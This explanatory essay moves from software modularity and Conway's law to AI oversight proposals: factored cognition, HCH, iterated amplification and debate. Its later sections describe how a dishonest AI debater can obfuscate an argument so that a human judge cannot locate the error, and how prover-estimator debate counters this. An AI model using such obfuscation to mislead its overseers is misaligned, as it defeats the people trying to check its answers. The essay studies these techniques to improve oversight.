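Linux and Mozilla also do different jobs, so the gap between them could come from the jobs or from the people who wrote the code. The computer scientist Melvin Conway had already argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that the people matter a great deal. According to *Conway's law*, an organisation that designs a system will produce a design whose structure copies the organisation's own communication structure. In one of his examples, a research firm assigned five people to write a compiler for the language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

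The kitchen and bathroom planners can save money on pipes only if they agree to run them through the shared wall. If they work in different cities and never speak, each will probably design a room that doesn't depend on the other's. If they share a desk, they may keep finding small savings that link the two rooms, until neither can move a tap without asking the other.

Researchers call the general idea the *mirroring hypothesis*. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested it in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* by comparing products that do the same job but come from different kinds of organisation. Some were open-source projects, in which many volunteers in different places write code that anyone may read and change. The others were written by small, dedicated teams, usually at a single firm. MacCormack and his colleagues matched products of five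 kinds, with two comparisons for operating systems because Solaris was about twice the size of the version of Linux it was paired with.

| Product | Open-source project | Cost | Dedicated team | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% | 2.3 |
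| Operating system | Linux | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% | 3.1 |
| Operating system | Linux | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% | 3.8 |

The open-source product had the lower propagation cost in all five categories. If each type of organisation were equally likely to produce the more modular product, this would happen only about 3% of the time. The largest difference within a pair is about a factor of six, although the study's abstract gives a figure of up to eight.

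The number of direct dependencies does not fully explain these gaps. Gnumeric had slightly more direct dependencies for its size than StarCalc, yet less than half the propagation cost. Berkeley DB's files were in many small folders, which could make it look modular to its designers, but a change to one file could still affect 43% of the system on average. MacCormack and colleagues add that the commercial managers they work with almost always think their designs are highly modular. Indirect dependencies are hard to see, and the neat diagrams managers draw on whiteboards rarely match the code.

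Gnumeric was the exception among the open-source products, so the researchers checked who had written it. Its credits listed 19 people, compared with 138 for GnuCash and 160 for AbiWord. One person had made almost 40% of the recorded changes, and four people had made about 70%. In Apache, an open-source web server with a propagation cost below 1%, the four busiest contributors had made less than 25%. The researchers concluded that Gnumeric, though open source, came from a small, close team, which fits the hypothesis.

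But the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the high number, and the code could also have influenced how many people worked on it. Gnumeric's yearly contributors fell from more than 50 to between 10 and 15. The researchers acknowledge that the tangled code may have driven volunteers away, since volunteers had to understand much of the program before they could safely change any of it.

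The same difficulty affects the whole comparison. Volunteers can choose among many young projects, and they probably prefer those where they can work on one part without learning the rest. The sample included only large, successful open-source projects, so tangled ones that attracted nobody would be missing. In that case, modular code would produce large, scattered communities, rather than such communities producing modular code. Designers may also have chosen their structures deliberately. A firm selling a fast product may accept more coupling to gain speed, while the founder of an open-source project needs modules that strangers can work on.

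Open-source projects often start later than their commercial rivals, so their developers can learn from earlier products. This can't easily explain the gap between Linux and Solaris, because both were based on UNIX and developed at about the same time. The researchers matched products by type and size but didn't test whether they had the same functions. Berkeley DB was available under an open-source licence, but they grouped it with the commercial products because a few people working closely together had written it.

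### Many studies, with exceptions

Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies of industries, firms and open collaborative projects. They define mirroring broadly as a match between the technical dependencies in a piece of work and the ties between the people doing it, such as talking regularly, sharing a building or having the same employer. They found that mirroring was common but not universal in industries and firms.

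Industries where the technology changes quickly are one exception. A firm in such an industry can benefit from knowing about components it doesn't make, for instance by keeping engineers who understand a component it buys from a supplier. The supplier can then design the component separately, but the firm will notice when a new version affects the rest of the product.

Open collaborative projects were a larger exception. This is compatible with the results from the matched pairs, because the two findings concern different things. MacCormack and colleagues asked whether scattered communities write more modular programs than close teams. Within a single project, researchers can ask whether contributors whose code is closely linked also have close ties with each other. Often they don't need such ties. Two strangers can work on strongly coupled files because everybody can read the shared code,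 run it and see what a change breaks.

Colfer and Baldwin argue that mirroring saves scarce mental effort. This supports the solver-relative view, because people who can find out about each other's work more easily have less need to match their teams to the dependencies. It also weakens the case for treating Conway's law as a strict law, because an organisation's structure makes some designs easier to produce than others but doesn't make the rest impossible.

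If products follow teams even some of the time, the domain can't be the only thing that shapes them. But the matched pairs hint that it matters too. Spreadsheets have the highest propagation cost in both groups, and operating systems have the lowest. MacCormack and colleagues mention that spreadsheets may need a more integrated design, then turn to the number of people who worked on Gnumeric. There was only one pair of spreadsheets, and the operating systems' low figures may partly reflect their size, since propagation cost tends to stay the same or fall as a program grows. Still, the task and the team together seem to explain the figures better than either does alone.

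Other researchers reverse Conway's claim and argue that firms organise themselves around their products. *Product and Organizational Modularity* credits Ron Sanchez and Joseph Mahoney (1996) with the influential version of this argument, and says that products and organisations shape each other. A dependency matrix of a finished product may therefore reflect what was convenient for its makers as well as what the task required.

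### When an old division stops working

Work can slow down when the people responsible for interdependent parts of a system don't communicate. MacCormack and colleagues describe a study of one software project in which developers finished tasks faster when their communication matched the dependencies between components. In a car project, teams that had matched their communication to the technical links with other subsystems produced higher-quality subsystems. Each study covers a single project, and good teams may be better at both communicating and engineering. But we should expect both results if a dependency causes more trouble when the people on either side of it don't talk.

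The harm can be much greater when an industry's technology changes. In *Architectural Innovation*, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) studied the makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers by shining light through a mask. They focused on innovations that change how components fit together but leave the components much the same. According to MacCormack and colleagues' summary, market leadership changed hands with each new generation of equipment.

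In early machines, the mask touched the wafer during exposure. The next generation kept a small gap between them to protect the mask. The older machines already had a mechanism for separating the two, but they needed the gap only while an operator aligned the mask and wafer. In the new machines, the gap stayed open during exposure, so an error in its width could blur the pattern. This familiar mechanism now affected the quality of the print, and its designers had to work more closely with those responsible for other parts.

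Kasper Instruments had been a leading maker of the older machines. When its engineers examined Canon's version of the new type, they dismissed it as a copy of their own machine. They recognised the components but missed the new dependencies between them. Henderson and Clark argue that a firm's departments, communication habits and ways of solving problems come to reflect what it knows about how components fit together, so its engineers stop asking about links that haven't mattered for years.

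This is fairly strong evidence that the technology affects which divisions work, because Kasper's successful division of the work became a handicap without anyone at Kasper changing it. It gives less support to the idea that a task has a permanent natural division, because the task in both generations was printing circuits, and the important dependencies changed because engineers at another firm found a different way of doing it. The study also covers only one industry, where leading firms could have fallen behind for other reasons, such as a new rival with better lenses.

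### Searching for a solution in parts

A firm can get stuck even if its technology stays the same and all its teams want the same thing. Suppose a company sells a phone with its charger, and a different team designs each. Both can use an old type of plug or a new one. The profits below, in millions, use the payoffs from part of an example by Marengo, Dosi and colleagues (2000), in *The Structure of Problem-Solving Knowledge and the Structure of Organisations*:

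| | Charger uses old plug | Charger uses new plug |
|---|---|---|
| **Phone uses old plug** | 2 | −2 |
| **Phone uses new plug** | −2 | 3 |

The company starts with the old plug on both the phone and the charger. If the phone team proposes the new plug, the company rejects it because changing the phone alone would cut profit from 2 to −2. It rejects the charger team's proposal for the same reason. Each team has tested every option it controls and correctly found that none is an improvement, so the company stays at 2 although it could earn 3. A single team in charge of both parts would try all four combinations and find the best one.

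Marengo and Dosi's *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving* turns this into a general model. A problem consists of N yes-or-no decisions and a ranking of all 2ᴺ possible plans. A division groups the decisions into blocks, which may overlap. At each step somebody changes one or more decisions within a single block, and the new plan replaces the old one if it ranks at least as high. The search ends when no change within any block would improve the plan.

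They assume that testing a plan costs nothing and that the comparison is always correct, so the company can get stuck even if nobody is lazy, selfish or mistaken. Markets don't solve the problem either. If separate firms sold the phone and the charger, customers with an old phone wouldn't buy the better charger, and the firm that made it would go out of business.

Marengo and Dosi give an example with three decisions. Written as strings of 0s and 1s, the eight plans rank from best to worst as follows:

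100, 010, 110, 011, 001, 000, 111, 101.

If three people each control one decision, the search can stop at 010, the second-best plan, because changing any one digit leads to a worse plan (110, 000 or 011). If the search starts from a random plan and the three people propose changes in random order, it reaches the best plan, 100, only 31% of the time. But if one person controls the first two decisions and another controls the third, the search always reaches 100, because the first person can change both digits of 010 at once.

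If one person instead controls the first and third decisions, or the second and third, the search can still stop at 010. So only one way of dividing the three decisions between two people without overlap reaches the best plan from every starting point. Defenders of the domain-fixed view have in mind problems like this, where the ranking determines the right division regardless of which one anyone prefers.

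Marengo and Dosi give a procedure for finding the smallest blocks of decisions that always lead to the best plan. It starts with each decision in its own block, checks whether the best plan is reachable from every other plan, and merges blocks where it isn't. But the procedure requires a complete ranking of the plans, and anyone who has that already knows the best plan. They conclude that finding the best division is harder than solving the problem itself. In this model the right division exists, but a firm can't find it early enough to use it.

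A wrong division can also be better for a while. In simulations with twelve decisions that all belonged together, Marengo and Dosi compared a search that changed one decision at a time with one that could change any number at once. The one-at-a-time search improved quickly, led for the first 180 steps, and then got stuck. The other search was still improving after 3,000 steps and eventually reached the best plan. If competitors could drive a firm out of business within the first 180 steps, the firm with the wrong division would be more likely to survive.

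Speed also depends on block size. Taking one decision out of the largest block roughly halves the expected search time, and firms that will settle for one of the best few plans can often use smaller blocks. But when the researchers kept changing the ranking, as a market with shifting tastes might, firms with large blocks took over, even in problems where every decision was independent. A change can leave a firm with a very poor plan, and one that can change many decisions at once is more likely to find a much better plan. In these simulations, the best division depended on how the decisions interacted, how long a firm could search, and how soon its answer would be out of date.

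### Asking a different question

The phone company can also divide the problem differently. It can ask which plug should be the company standard and whether both parts will follow it, instead of asking each team which plug to use. If both parts follow the standard, profit is 2 with the old one and 3 with the new one. Otherwise, profit is −2. The company can now make one decision at a time. It first gets both parts to follow the standard, then changes the standard from old to new, and profit rises at both steps.

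Marengo and colleagues prove that every problem of this type has some description that separates it fully into independent parts. This seems to strongly support the design-choice view, but the general result is less useful than it sounds. One way to get such a description is to number all the plans from worst to best and write the numbers in binary. Changing any 0 to a 1 then always improves the plan, so each digit can be a separate decision. However, people can only number the plans this way if they already know which one is best.

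The company standard is more useful because the managers can think of it without knowing every profit. They only need to know that mismatched plugs are a disaster. Like IBM's instruction set for System/360, the standard is a design rule, and it works only if somebody can make both teams change together.

### Too many modules or too few

Designers of complicated products rarely know their problem this well. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) quotes a press account of how a team of as many as 500 people developed Intel's Itanium processor. Separate groups designed the modules without knowing exactly how they would fit together. When the team first assembled the modules in a floor plan in mid-1996, the chip was far too large to manufacture economically. Trimming the modules didn't solve the problem, because they kept growing as engineers filled in the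 details. Intel had to switch to a new manufacturing process that made every wire and transistor smaller.

The engineers then tried to speed up the slowest signals on the chip with small design changes. Many of these changes upset the timing elsewhere, and a change to one module could create work for several hundred people. According to Ethiraj and Levinthal, designers in this position have to decide correctly how many modules to have, what to put in each, how the elements inside a module should interact, and what the interfaces between modules should be.

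They used a simulation to study what happens when designers get the number of modules wrong. Each simulated problem has a true, near-decomposable structure. The designers may divide it correctly, merge modules that should be separate, or split up parts that belong together. The designers then try to improve the design through small changes and, in some versions, also by combining modules from different designs.

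Too few modules and too many are both harmful, but too many is worse. With too few, improvement is slow and designers may settle too early on an inferior design. With too many, improvements to one module keep disturbing the others, and the design may keep changing without getting better. Having too many was still worse when designers could combine modules as well as make small changes.

To see why, suppose the phone company sells ten different phones, each with its own charger, and each pair has the profits shown in the table. There are twenty decisions, and the correct division gives each of ten teams one phone and its charger. Each team tries four combinations, so the company reaches its maximum profit of 30 after 40 trials. If it merges the teams in pairs, each of the five larger teams has four decisions and needs 16 trials to check every combination. The company still earns 30, but only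 after 80 trials.

Now suppose it creates twenty teams, one for every phone and every charger, and each starts with a random plug. If the two teams for a product take turns, they are equally likely to settle on the old plug or the new one. The average total profit is 25, and the chance of reaching 30 is less than one in a thousand. If both teams make their changes at the same time, a phone and charger that start with different plugs never match. When the phone has the old plug and the charger has the new one, the phone team switches to new while the charger team switches to old. They still don't match, so both switch back. Half the products start mismatched and stay that way, so the average total profit is only 2.5.

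Real teams would soon notice, and one could wait for the other. Waiting is harder when each of several hundred people depends on many others, as at Intel. Ethiraj and Levinthal also find that moderate disturbance is useful because it encourages designers to search further. For example, if the phone and charger both have the old plug and a shortage forces the phone team to use the new one, the charger team will follow and the company will earn more.

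The simulation gives designers a reason to prefer larger modules when they are unsure, but it can't show that real products have a true structure. Ethiraj and Levinthal build such a structure into every simulated problem and measure how much worse designs perform when they depart from it. If a product had several good divisions, a designer might have too many modules by the standard of one but the right number by the standard of another.

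Their result also seems to conflict with that of Marengo and Dosi, whose smallest blocks did best at first. This is probably because Marengo and Dosi's firms compare complete plans and never accept a change that makes the whole worse, so they can get stuck but can't keep cycling through the same plans. Ethiraj and Levinthal's designers improve their own modules while other people's changes alter what counts as an improvement. A firm that can test the whole product after every change can therefore use smaller modules than one that, like the Itanium team, works on the pieces separately for a long time before combining them.

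## Can every reasoning problem be split into small pieces?

The groups that designed Itanium's modules worked on them for a long time before combining them. *Factored cognition* is a proposal to do complex reasoning with much smaller pieces. The wiki page *Factored Cognition* describes these as many small, mostly independent tasks, and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who developed the idea at the research organisation Ought, wanted one person to be able to finish each in minutes. Goldhaber and Evans add in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the pieces should be self-contained. Someone working on part of a hard physics problem shouldn't need to see the whole problem, or even know that it is about physics.

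A manager or programmer needs a good way to divide one problem. Supporters of factored cognition hope to use it for almost anything people might ask of an advanced AI system, so they need nearly every problem to have a good division into very small parts.

### One question, two levels

The best-known version is HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), which the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which they can ask further questions. The machine answers exactly as that person would if they had the machine too. In effect, the person consults copies of themselves, who consult more copies, and so on.

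Suppose a city asks whether to build a tram line or a bus lane. (Christiano and two colleagues use a similar example, but the figures here are invented.) Each copy has a few minutes and sees only its own question:

```
Should the city build the tram line or the bus lane?
|-- Which would be more useful?
|-- Which would cost less over thirty years?
|   |-- What would each cost to build?   tram £400m, bus £100m
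|   |-- What would each cost to run?     tram £10m a year, bus £25m
|   `-- How should we weigh later costs? discount by 5% a year
`-- What could go wrong?
```

The copy with the cost question gets three answers. At 5%, thirty yearly payments of £1 are worth about £15.40 today, so the tram costs £554 million and the bus lane £484 million. The copy reports that the bus lane is about £70 million cheaper. The person at the top combines this with the other two copies' reports and decides. If all three copies at the first level ask three questions each, the tree involves thirteen people, each with little to do.

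Splitting the problem this way is attractive because each step is easy to check. An auditor who doubts the figure for the tram can look at three short answers and one sum, and ignore the rest. But the division can fail when both branches need the same information. Without discounting, the tram would be £150 million cheaper, so the result depends on one small answer. The copy who compares usefulness also has to weigh future passengers against present ones, and if that copy doesn't discount, the person at the top will combine discounted and undiscounted figures. Running costs depend on the number of vehicles, which depends on a passenger forecast that someone in the other branch is making. The person at the top can put the discount rate and the forecast into the questions, but only after realising that both branches need them.

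In a later version, often called strong HCH, the copies can also write to each other and share a memory. This gives supporters a quick argument that the method is general. A computer program is a long list of tiny steps, and the copies could carry out one step each. In this sense, every reasoning problem that a computer can solve splits into small pieces.

But somebody has to write the program first, and a person who adds two digits and passes on the carry doesn't know what the whole calculation is for. They can check the addition, but not whether the program answers the right question or does something harmful. Factored cognition needs pieces that are small but still make sense to the people working on them, which is a much stronger requirement than being small.

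Supporters have practical reasons for wanting such pieces. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, says the aim is to build AI assistants that only try to help their operators and that can compete with systems built without this safeguard. Developers can record what people do in ten minutes more easily than what they do in ten years, so they could train an AI system to imitate the short tasks and then combine many copies. If each copy only answers its own question, and all the messages are in plain English, an overseer can follow how the system reached its conclusion. But if the method can't handle some valuable problems, developers will have a strong incentive to use other methods for them.

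Christiano was unsure how capable such a system would be. He wrote that HCH built from an AI's predictions of a person could not outperform that AI, and guessed that it would probably do worse.

### Training on the pieces

The HCH tree has no bottom, so nobody can build it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to approximate it called *iterated amplification*. A person, H, works with several copies of an AI system, X:

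1. H receives a question, asks X a few subquestions, and combines X's answers into a final one.
2. X trains on the result, learning to give H's final answer directly.
3. H then works with the improved X on harder questions, and the process repeats.

One of their test problems is like finding where a card ends up after 13 identical shuffles of a 64-card pack. H asks X where the card is after six shuffles, asks where a card in that position would be after another six, and then looks up where the last shuffle moves it. At first X can't help, but H can trace two or three shuffles alone. Once X has learned to do that, the two together can trace up to seven. As X learns each longer sequence, the limit rises to 15, then 31, then 63.

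The researchers tried five problems of this kind, and amplification learned all of them with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, because a second AI system learned to imitate H's part. Training on the correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

However, H was a short program instead of a person, and the researchers had written the right division into it. They acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real problems. Their argument that people can is an analogy with organisations, which often outperform individuals even though their members have conflicting interests. They also point out that amplification can work with a less efficient division than a firm can. If ten copies working together do even 10% better than one, X can learn from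 them, however wasteful the arrangement.

X can also stop using the division after training. Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained system will often treat a problem as a whole, since solving the parts independently can be much less efficient. This makes the method more practical, because a good division is needed only during training. But an overseer who wants to know why the finished system prefers the bus lane no longer has a tree to inspect.

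### One path through the tree

The full tree of questions can be enormous. If each person asks three questions and there are ten levels, the bottom level has 59,049 questions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method that examines only one path through it. Two AI systems give answers and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information.

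They describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are in some range. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many there are up to 50. If she gives the true number, 15, she is committed to 11 between 51 and 100, where there are only 10. Bob challenges that half, Alice has to divide it again, and they continue in the same way. After six challenges she may be left claiming that 91 is prime, and the judge only has to check that 91 is 7 × 13. For a range of a billion numbers, about 30 challenges are enough.

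Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides of a debate play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an impossibly long time. They offer the theorem as an analogy, and say that whether debate works with people and real AI systems is an empirical question. In their one small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing systems chose the pixels.

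The proposal relies on Irving and colleagues' explicit claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the example, Bob can refute Alice because he can count primes and so knows which half contains the error. With debate, the judge doesn't have to read the whole tree, but someone still has to know where in it to look for the error.

### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, Ought tested how well people could work in small pieces. The experiment was based on an idea from Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind amplification. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the code and a page of notes to another who had not seen the work.

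The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle, so many teams gave up, or ran out of players, after about as much work as one person might have needed. Only 25 of the puzzles had more than five players. The success rate was poor, but it doesn't show how much longer a relay would need. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working. In a later comment, one of the organisers said the difficulty might have come from the puzzles, the teams or the software.

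The individual puzzles are more informative than the average. In one that the players solved quickly, the task is to count the 30-day attendance records in which a pupil is never absent three days running and is late at most once. There are about 200 trillion possible records, but a program can go through the days in order and keep only six counts. Each is the number of allowed records so far with a particular number of late days (zero or one) and a particular number of absences in a row at the end (zero, one or two). The interface between one day and the next is therefore very narrow.

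The puzzle with the longest relay, of 41 players, has a similar structure. It asks how many numbers of up to 40 digits use every digit from 0 to 9 and have neighbouring digits that differ by one. A program can go through the digits in order, remembering only the latest digit and which digits have appeared. The players made good progress, but their code did not record that the first digit had appeared, and nobody found the faulty line. The puzzle divided well, but finding the bug required someone to understand both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes was not enough time to do that.

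A participant recalled that the best turns began with a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which took ten minutes and didn't require understanding the rest. In the worst turns, the participant opened a ten-page document and spent the whole time reading it. Because catching up uses part of each turn, doubling a turn's length would more than double the time left for progress. If catching up takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for progress and a thirty-minute turn leaves 22. A job with 45 minutes of real work would then take about 225 minutes in short turns and about an hour in long ones. We should expect this on the solver-relative view, because whether a puzzle splits into pieces depends on how much one person can do with a piece.

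The relay also differed from HCH in that players worked one after another and could see the original puzzle and everybody's notes. In 2019 Ought went on to run experiments in which people worked on separate branches of a tree and saw only their own question. Having the context made the relay easier in one respect, but having to read it also made the task harder.

### Are small pieces a bureaucracy?

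Wentworth thought the relay had failed just as anyone with experience of companies would expect. In 2022 he published a forum post that he called a rant, warning readers that it gave his underlying intuitions and that his considered view was usually kinder. In it, he calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and argues that real bureaucracies work badly, even though most people in them are honestly trying to help, because good interfaces and people who can coordinate are scarce. He makes the same point with his slogan that solvers don't get to choose the factorisation.

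Wentworth's example is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to write a better one than the two of them together. Companies have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and he thinks they still have no good general solution.

He also gives a participant's account of the relay, in which the notes were mostly useless and one person usually solved the whole puzzle in a single turn, ignoring them. If that is right, even the successes are not evidence for factored cognition. However, the account is second-hand, and Goldhaber and Evans say that players quickly built on each other's work in the attendance puzzle.

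Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that HCH differs from a real bureaucracy in several ways. Office workers have aims of their own, but an AI system trained only to answer questions might not. A firm has to teach its procedures to every employee, whereas developers could train one AI system in an elaborate procedure and then copy it. Amplification could also imitate organisations far larger than any that exist. If each copy can ask two questions, a hundred rounds correspond to 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰. Shah added later that large organisations often have awkward rules because of outside pressures, which HCH presumably wouldn't face.

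Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but thought that if the proposals depend on it, researchers should be testing it on people now. He was less persuaded by the argument about motives, because he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. On size, he observed that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations give him some support, since too many modules did more harm than too few even though all the designers were trying to improve the product.

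He also described a danger that doesn't require bad motives. A copy far down the tree might reply with something alarming and persuasive instead of answering its question, and the person above might find it important enough to pass on. If everyone passes on the most persuasive of three answers, after ten levels the person at the top reads the most persuasive of 59,049 messages, which may not be the most accurate. Copies could avoid this by sticking to their own questions, but then they couldn't report a serious problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

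The relay shouldn't have changed Shah's mind much, because he had predicted a similar result. Before it began, he wrote that a relay on one hard puzzle would need more than 250 hours of work, and would probably fail unless one of the players could solve it alone in ten minutes. For an easier puzzle, he thought it plausible that the fifth person would ignore the earlier notes and work out the answer, which closely resembles the story Wentworth later heard. Shah says he would have been much more hopeful with 30 minutes per person, so he disagrees with Wentworth more about how closely the experiment's conditions resemble those of an AI system than about the experiment itself.

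An engineer who commented on the post gave a reason to doubt that longer turns would be enough. On his projects, ten people could design a better device than any one of them could alone, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge largely overlapped. He would sketch algorithms and read laser specifications, although he wasn't the best person for either job. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was to change the algorithm, and nobody who knew about only one of them would have thought of it. He was sure that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

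This objection is harder to answer than the complaint about bureaucracy. In the phone company's case, the two teams could list their options and see that the plugs had to match. In the engineer's case, nobody sees the link between the laser and the algorithm until someone who knows the details of both has an idea that involves them, so a person dividing the design into questions can't include that link. Supporters can reply that one copy could ask others to look for such links between every pair of parts. With 20 parts there are 190 pairs, which is manageable, but each pair needs someone who understands both parts well enough to find a link, and learning that much may take more than ten minutes.

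Wentworth agrees that division sometimes works, as in production lines and competitive markets for interchangeable goods, and he is more optimistic about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. But he argues that division would have to work more generally for factored cognition to be the main way of making AI safe. People would have to divide the problem of AI alignment, then its subproblems, and so on, and one part that they couldn't divide could spoil the result. If each of 100 subproblems independently had a 99% chance of dividing well, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them did.

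So neither the factories and firms that supporters often mention nor Wentworth's examples of bad contracts settle whether every reasoning problem can be split into small pieces. The bad contracts show only that some problems are hard for people to divide with the methods they have used so far. Supporters could still hope that AI systems will find divisions that people have missed, or that alignment happens to need only parts that divide well.

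### Wrong, but nobody knows where

Anyone who submitted the 41 players' result to Project Euler would have learned that it was wrong, but not which line contained the error. The same difficulty can arise in debate, and a dishonest debater can cause it on purpose. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She says it has no factor between 2 and its square root, divides that range into a thousand smaller ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and Alice doesn't need to know which one to make the argument. Bob can run a quick test which proves that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. He has to challenge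 one of the thousand claims, and if he guesses, he has a one in a thousand chance of picking the false one. If Alice then divides the range he picks into a thousand again, his chance of guessing right both times is one in a million.

Bob's test is itself a good division of the problem into roughly 2,000 multiplications with remainders, each of which a judge could check with a computer. So the same question can be divided into easy parts or into parts that nobody can solve, and the rules let the liar choose the division. Here the judge could get around this by running the test, but there may be no similar test for a claim about an economy or a very large program. Barnes found that obfuscated arguments came up naturally in experiments.

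An obvious remedy is to forbid such divisions. A 2024 protocol does this by requiring debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win without enormous computing power, but the requirement removes most of the benefit of following one path. For example, a programmer defending a large change to some software would have to document how and why every piece of it works.

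### Betting on the pieces

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the path but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides the problem into claims. Bob, the estimator, now gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a claim where his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim.

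With the 600-digit number, Bob can say that each of the thousand ranges has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. He then expects one of the thousand claims to be false (1,000 × 0.1%), which fits his view that the number isn't prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so 99.9% is reasonable as far as she can tell for any range she picks, and on average she gains nothing. Obfuscation no longer helps her, because she now has to find the error herself.

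Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. But the proof requires Alice to settle on a strategy first, so that Bob can respond to it, and it shows only that he succeeds on average over many questions.

Suppose Alice makes the same argument honestly about a number that really is prime. Bob can again give every range 99.9%. The correct figure is 100%, but wherever Alice objects, she can show only that he was wrong by a tenth of a percentage point. Her argument is correct, but she can't win with it because Bob can't tell it from the dishonest one.

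The theorem that honest provers win excludes such cases by requiring *stability*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the separate claims must not greatly affect whether the conclusion is true. Alice's argument fails this condition badly. If each claim's probability falls from 100% to 99.9%, the conclusion can go from certainly true to certainly false, because one false claim is enough to make it false.

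A different kind of argument can pass. Suppose Alice claims that a program works, and the judge will accept this if at least 900 of 1,000 tests succeed. If Bob gives each test a 99.9% chance of success, one failure is expected, and the chance of more than 100 failures is below 1% no matter how the failures are correlated. Small doubts about each test therefore hardly affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a similar example, in which a programmer provides enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if no single test is convincing.

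Stability protects the honest prover. Without it, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, so in theory the protocol fails mainly by rejecting true answers. This is safer than accepting false ones, but it limits what the method can be used for. For example, if a developer asks an AI system for the best design and has to reject it because its only known justification is unstable, the developer gains nothing from the system's ability.

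The condition therefore assumes that each question in the domain has at least one division whose parts the prover can solve and whose conclusion has some slack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is natural where the parts depend on fuzzy human judgements, since people should be suspicious of any argument that relies on getting many imprecise claims exactly right. HCH has the same weakness. A tree with four levels below the top, in which everyone above the bottom level asks three questions, contains 121 answers. If each is right 99% of the time and any mistake would spoil the result, the final answer has only about a 30% chance of being sound.

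Many important questions may have the necessary slack. Historians can often support a conclusion with several independent documents, and engineers can add safety margins. But other questions depend on a single detail, such as whether a long password-checking program has one line that lets strangers in. Testing can make such a flaw less likely, but even a thousand tests can miss the one case an attacker needs.

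This assumption also fits the domain-fixed view only partly. The debaters don't control whether a stable division exists, and a prover who can't find one will lose. But one is enough, and if there are several, Alice can use any of them. Whether the assumption holds also depends on what she can compute, so a question can be suitable for a strong AI system but not for a weaker one.

### Results from 2026

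Stability turned out to be hard to define correctly. In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that their main theorem had contained an error, which three of the six researchers found and fixed. The corrected definition uses the probability of each claim taken alone, instead of its probability given other claims.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a new protocol whose guarantees hold in the worst case, not just on average. It also returns to the original theory's stricter standard, under which an honest debater has a winning strategy whatever the other side does. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) instead argues that the theory should focus on learning. Early work assumed an AI system that could already solve the problem, so the only question was how to convince a judge. In practice, debaters have to learn to solve and divide problems,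 and a proof that a good strategy exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

Experiments have mostly tested an easier question, whether a judge does better after hearing two sides than one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three earlier studies in which human and AI judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

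*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concludes that a weaker judge can give a stronger AI system more accurate rewards in training after hearing a debate. But a judge can benefit from hearing a critic even if nobody divides the problem, so these results support debate more than factored cognition. The paper also cites a comparison of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

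## What AI systems show when they divide their work

Debate and amplification exist mainly as theory and small experiments, but developers already divide large practical tasks among AI systems. In 2022 a common method was least-to-most prompting, in which a language model splits a hard question into easier ones and answers them in order. Developers now often give the pieces to *agents*, language models that work in many steps, use tools such as a search engine or a code editor, and adjust to what they find.

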